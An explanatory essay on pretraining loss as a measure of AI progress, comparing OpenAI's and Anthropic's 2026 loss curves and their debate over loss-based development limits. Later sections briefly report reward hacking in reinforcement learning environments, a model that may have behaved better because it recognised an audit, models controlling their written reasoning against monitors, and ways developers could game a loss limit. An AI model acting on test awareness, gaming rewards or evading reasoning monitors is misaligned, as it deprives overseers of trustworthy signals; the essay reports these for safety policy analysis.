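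Loss also stays useful for longer than a benchmark does. According to Pachocki, the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would be pointless to run on GPT-2. OpenAI has tracked loss throughout this period. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it might give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

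Pachocki lists four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a measure. Developers use different data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It does not reflect improvements made outside pretraining, such as reasoning in writing. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

### Comparing one developer with another

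Two developers can report different losses for equally good models because they use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a text contains fewer of them.

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000-byte file (a byte is roughly one character of English text or code). Model A's tokens average 4 bytes, so it splits the file into 250 tokens, and its loss is 0.8 per token. Model B's tokens average 5 bytes, so it splits the file into 200 tokens, and its loss is 1.0 per token. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well even though A's loss per token is 20% lower.

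Dividing by the length of the tokens solves this problem:

bits per byte = L / (average bytes per token × ln 2)

Both models score 0.29 on this measure. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested in a statement reproduced by thezvi that developers may need to report bits per byte in future.

Microsoft did not need the conversion, because OpenAI let it test its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own data and the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released Sol by July, so the model Microsoft reported in late November roughly matched OpenAI's public models from that summer. This was useful news about a developer that had not ranked near the top. The loss does not show how good Microsoft's finished products are, because those also depend on later training.

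Even this comparison is not entirely neutral, because the test data are OpenAI's code. A developer whose training data resemble that code has an advantage over one that trained more on, say, medical papers, and converting to bits per byte would not remove that advantage. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem for OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data make their predictions of code a poor guide to their general abilities.

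Anthropic's losses, measured on its own data and in its own units, run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable. OpenAI's figures are much higher, but the difference in units alone could account for most of the gap. If OpenAI's tokens average 4 bytes, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 converts to 0.27 bits per byte, not far from the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2.

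The shapes of the curves still show how far internal models were ahead of released ones in pretraining loss. In August 2026, before the public could use Fable 5.2, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238. That is almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by the time it published the curve. By November, Anthropic's best internal model was 0.012 below Fable 5.2. OpenAI's internal model from November was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap equal to about ten weeks of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace.

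Developers could make loss levels comparable too by testing their base models on the same fresh text, such as news articles and code written after all the models had finished training. As in CASP, no entrant could have trained on the answers. But companies that sell access to a model normally provide only the finished version, so developers would have to take part or give an outside evaluator access to their base models.

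### Equal losses and unequal abilities

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's curve together with a criticism of the metric. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it to set limits. The most important is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan shows this by setting loss against the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

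| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and for 18 months its gains came only from training done after pretraining. Someone who saw only the losses would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

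GPT-4.5 is a more awkward case for Pachocki, because it had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. If regulators had barred models with a loss below 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

But o3 also differed from GPT-4.5 in its later training, because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o is a better match for GPT-4.5, since neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. So the model with lower loss did score higher when the two models' later training was more similar.

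Pretraining loss is a poor guide to the size of the gain, though. If every drop of 0.028 added 10 points, the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have added about 50. The actual gain was 27, even though OpenAI had presumably also improved its later training. Part of the mismatch may come from the AECI, whose points need not represent equal steps in ability either.

Anthropic's models show both the strength and the weakness of the metric:

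| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

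The three Sonnet models gained more than 10 points with no visible change in loss. From Fable 5 onwards, however, models with lower loss scored higher, except for the August internal model. Ranking these seven models by loss alone would have given almost the same order as ranking them by score.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as thezvi points out about OpenAI's figures, everything tends to improve over time. Loss and ability would therefore improve together even if neither had much effect on the other. The August model and Fable 5.2 are an informative exception. Their losses differ by only 0.001, but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher, perhaps because its later training was better.

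Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This fits the figures, provided the developer does competent work after pretraining. A good base model is a sign that a capable product is within reach, but a developer may still be able to build one from a mediocre base model.

Relying on loss can also date an acceleration to the wrong year. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's discussion thread, attributes the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's index to OpenAI alone. But OpenAI's loss hardly moved that year, and the loss curve shows its acceleration in 2026.

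Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from the same reinforcement learning gain as OpenAI's in 2024. But Anthropic's losses also fell, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, so better pretraining probably contributed to its speed-up. Better pretraining can have contributed very little to OpenAI's.

### The sudden fall of 2026

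METR examined OpenAI's curve within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times, and notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much.

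The ratio depends heavily on the slow years. According to thezvi, there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and the decline in loss resumed with GPT-5.3. Progress was faster before GPT-4. OpenAI introduced GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the fall of 0.08 between them took at most 15 months. A single line from 2022 to early 2026 averages this fast start with the long plateau. The pace of 2026 is less unusual compared with 2022 than with 2024.

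This pattern supports the idea that OpenAI had put off gains in pretraining and then caught up. It had reasons to wait. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed on its release in February 2025, while researchers were finding more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a training run large enough to keep GPT-5 on the old trend would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI had problems with its pretraining and later fixed them.

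OpenAI's explanation is similar. A footnote to Pachocki's post attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. However, AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The pace should slow again in 2027 if most of the fall was a one-off recovery, but it may not if AI's share of the work is growing.

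Anthropic's curve is a useful check. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by about 0.035 a year between Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff received in February 2026, and its internal model of November 2026. By this rough calculation, the rate of decline doubled for Anthropic and rose sevenfold for OpenAI.

Most of the difference comes from the earlier years. Before the break, OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year and Anthropic's by about 6%. In 2026 both fell by between 15% and 20% a year, so the two companies were apparently improving at similar speeds by then. Comparing percentages corrects for the different units, but not for the different data.

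Larger training runs are a less convincing explanation at Anthropic. According to Faisal, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable at the time, with less than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on OpenAI's old trend. Kaplan credits better algorithms.

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small. A small sample of one company's code might happen to suit certain models. For example, newer models may have been trained on more documents about the software tools this code uses, and would then predict it better without being better in general.

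OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. The new tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens instead of about 100,000, so its tokens may be longer. If they were 5% longer on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have scored 0.956 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a much larger improvement than the curve shows. Correcting for this would show more progress before 2026 and a smaller acceleration. The steep fall among the later models would remain unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

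The other companies' figures make a pure artefact unlikely. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different data. Microsoft's separately trained model did about as well on OpenAI's code as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model did. A good score there therefore does not seem to require OpenAI's training data.

METR later offered a reason why loss broke its trend while other measures did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR note of 5 December proposes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures single predictions, but most benchmarks let a model write at length before answering. If one base model predicted text much better than another but gained less from a long chain of reasoning, its loss would improve more than its benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis,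 in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

Even a perfectly accurate loss curve would not show what a model can do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki concedes the point, writing that it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would emerge at those levels.

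Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. At METR's recent rate, the loss of the company's released models would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, while at the earlier rate it would take nearly three years. Loss can help estimate when new abilities might appear, but the prediction that any will appear at that level rests on a few past examples.

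The examples also have other possible explanations. OpenAI's mathematical results began after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but it may have improved its reinforcement learning at the same time. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the events but questions whether the lower loss caused the leap in mathematics. To find out, OpenAI could give an older base model the same later training and test it on the same problems. If it solved far fewer, pretraining would be the likely cause.

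Loss also has an unknown floor, which makes the numbers even harder to interpret. Some choices in a text are arbitrary, and no model can predict them reliably. If a programmer is equally likely to pick any of 20 names for a new variable, even an ideal model would have an average loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, on that name. If one token in ten were a choice like this, those tokens would add 0.30 to the average loss over the whole text. Better models can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor.

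The next table compares the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with a fall from 0.76 to the upper end of Pachocki's range. It shows how much of the avoidable loss each fall would remove, for three possible floors.

| Fall in loss | Floor at 0 | Floor at 0.4 | Floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 8% | 17% | 38% |

With a floor at 0, the two falls are equally large in proportion. With a floor at 0.6, the second fall removes almost twice the share of the loss above the floor, although it is smaller in absolute terms. Pachocki expects this effect and writes that, as models approach the floor, progress will appear to slow, while smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Observers who judged OpenAI by the slope of its loss curve might then think it was stalling when it was making its biggest advances.

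Gregory Lewis, who doubts that any capability measure has equal steps, compares loss to reaction time in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. The millisecond is a good unit for reaction time, but reacting 50 milliseconds sooner does not make a driver safer by a fixed amount. Likewise, a 0.05 difference in loss measures exactly how much better one model predicts a text than another, but its relation to their usefulness can change along the scale.

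Loss is much smoother than most test scores. If a model raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 10%, its loss on that token falls from 4.61 to 2.30. The model will usually still choose a different token, so its score on an all-or-nothing test probably won't change. Loss can therefore show improvement long before a model completes any task that depends on that improvement.

This makes the metric most useful to a developer comparing two of its own base models. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that some abilities appeared only below a certain loss, which suggests that the metric can help forecast abilities too. But researchers can find each threshold only after at least one model has crossed it, so they have no way to calibrate the metric for an ability that no model has yet shown.

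### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but objects to basing the limits on loss.

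One objection is that developers could game a limit on loss. They now want their loss to be as low as possible, but under a limit they would want to report a high one. 机器之心 summarises several ways Kaplan thinks a developer could do this without harming the finished product. It could change how it adjusts the model at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, adopt a method that does not predict tokens one after another, or use test data in a format unlike the training data. It could also keep the loss high without deliberately cheating, by no longer choosing methods that lower it.

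Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so such changes would cost very little. To lower its score on a general capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could detect a lie more easily.

The argument is strong for products but somewhat weaker for internal models, which have no customers. A developer could delay the final training of an internal model to keep its score below a limit, but its own researchers would then have to work with a less capable tool.

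Kaplan also fears that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which might be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its users want. Developers could also avoid the limit by moving ordinary text prediction into the later stage of training.

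Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four models that went through later training in the same period. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores, from the smallest base model to the largest, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan rightly treats this as preliminary. Four models from one company are a small sample, and Fable 5.2 was the best at recognising when it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. The scores also compare base models of different sizes, so they do not show what happens when a developer gives a small base model much more reinforcement learning, which is what worries Kaplan.

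Pachocki argues for limiting pretraining on safety grounds. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without reasoning in writing, which leaves less for people to monitor. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Kaplan agrees that this is a problem, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that the AI models used to monitor other models will become stronger too. Neither company has published a test of which effect is larger.

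Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished system. According to Faisal, these would be a capability score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the results on internal models. Kaplan also supports a waiting period after training before a developer uses a new frontier model for AI research.

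A limit on a capability index would have caught o3, which a limit on loss would have missed. But such an index has its own faults, including arbitrary weights and steps of uncertain size, and a developer can measure it only after much of the training is over. A rule that used either loss or the index to trigger a closer examination would be harder to evade than one that relied on a single threshold, and would do less damage if the threshold were in the wrong place.

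The two companies agree more about training compute, which neither thinks should be the main measure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models partly by whether a developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that line. Kaplan considers loss a much better indicator of ability than total training compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar point on the grounds that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, but a developer whose methods keep improving could eventually train a leading model below that too.
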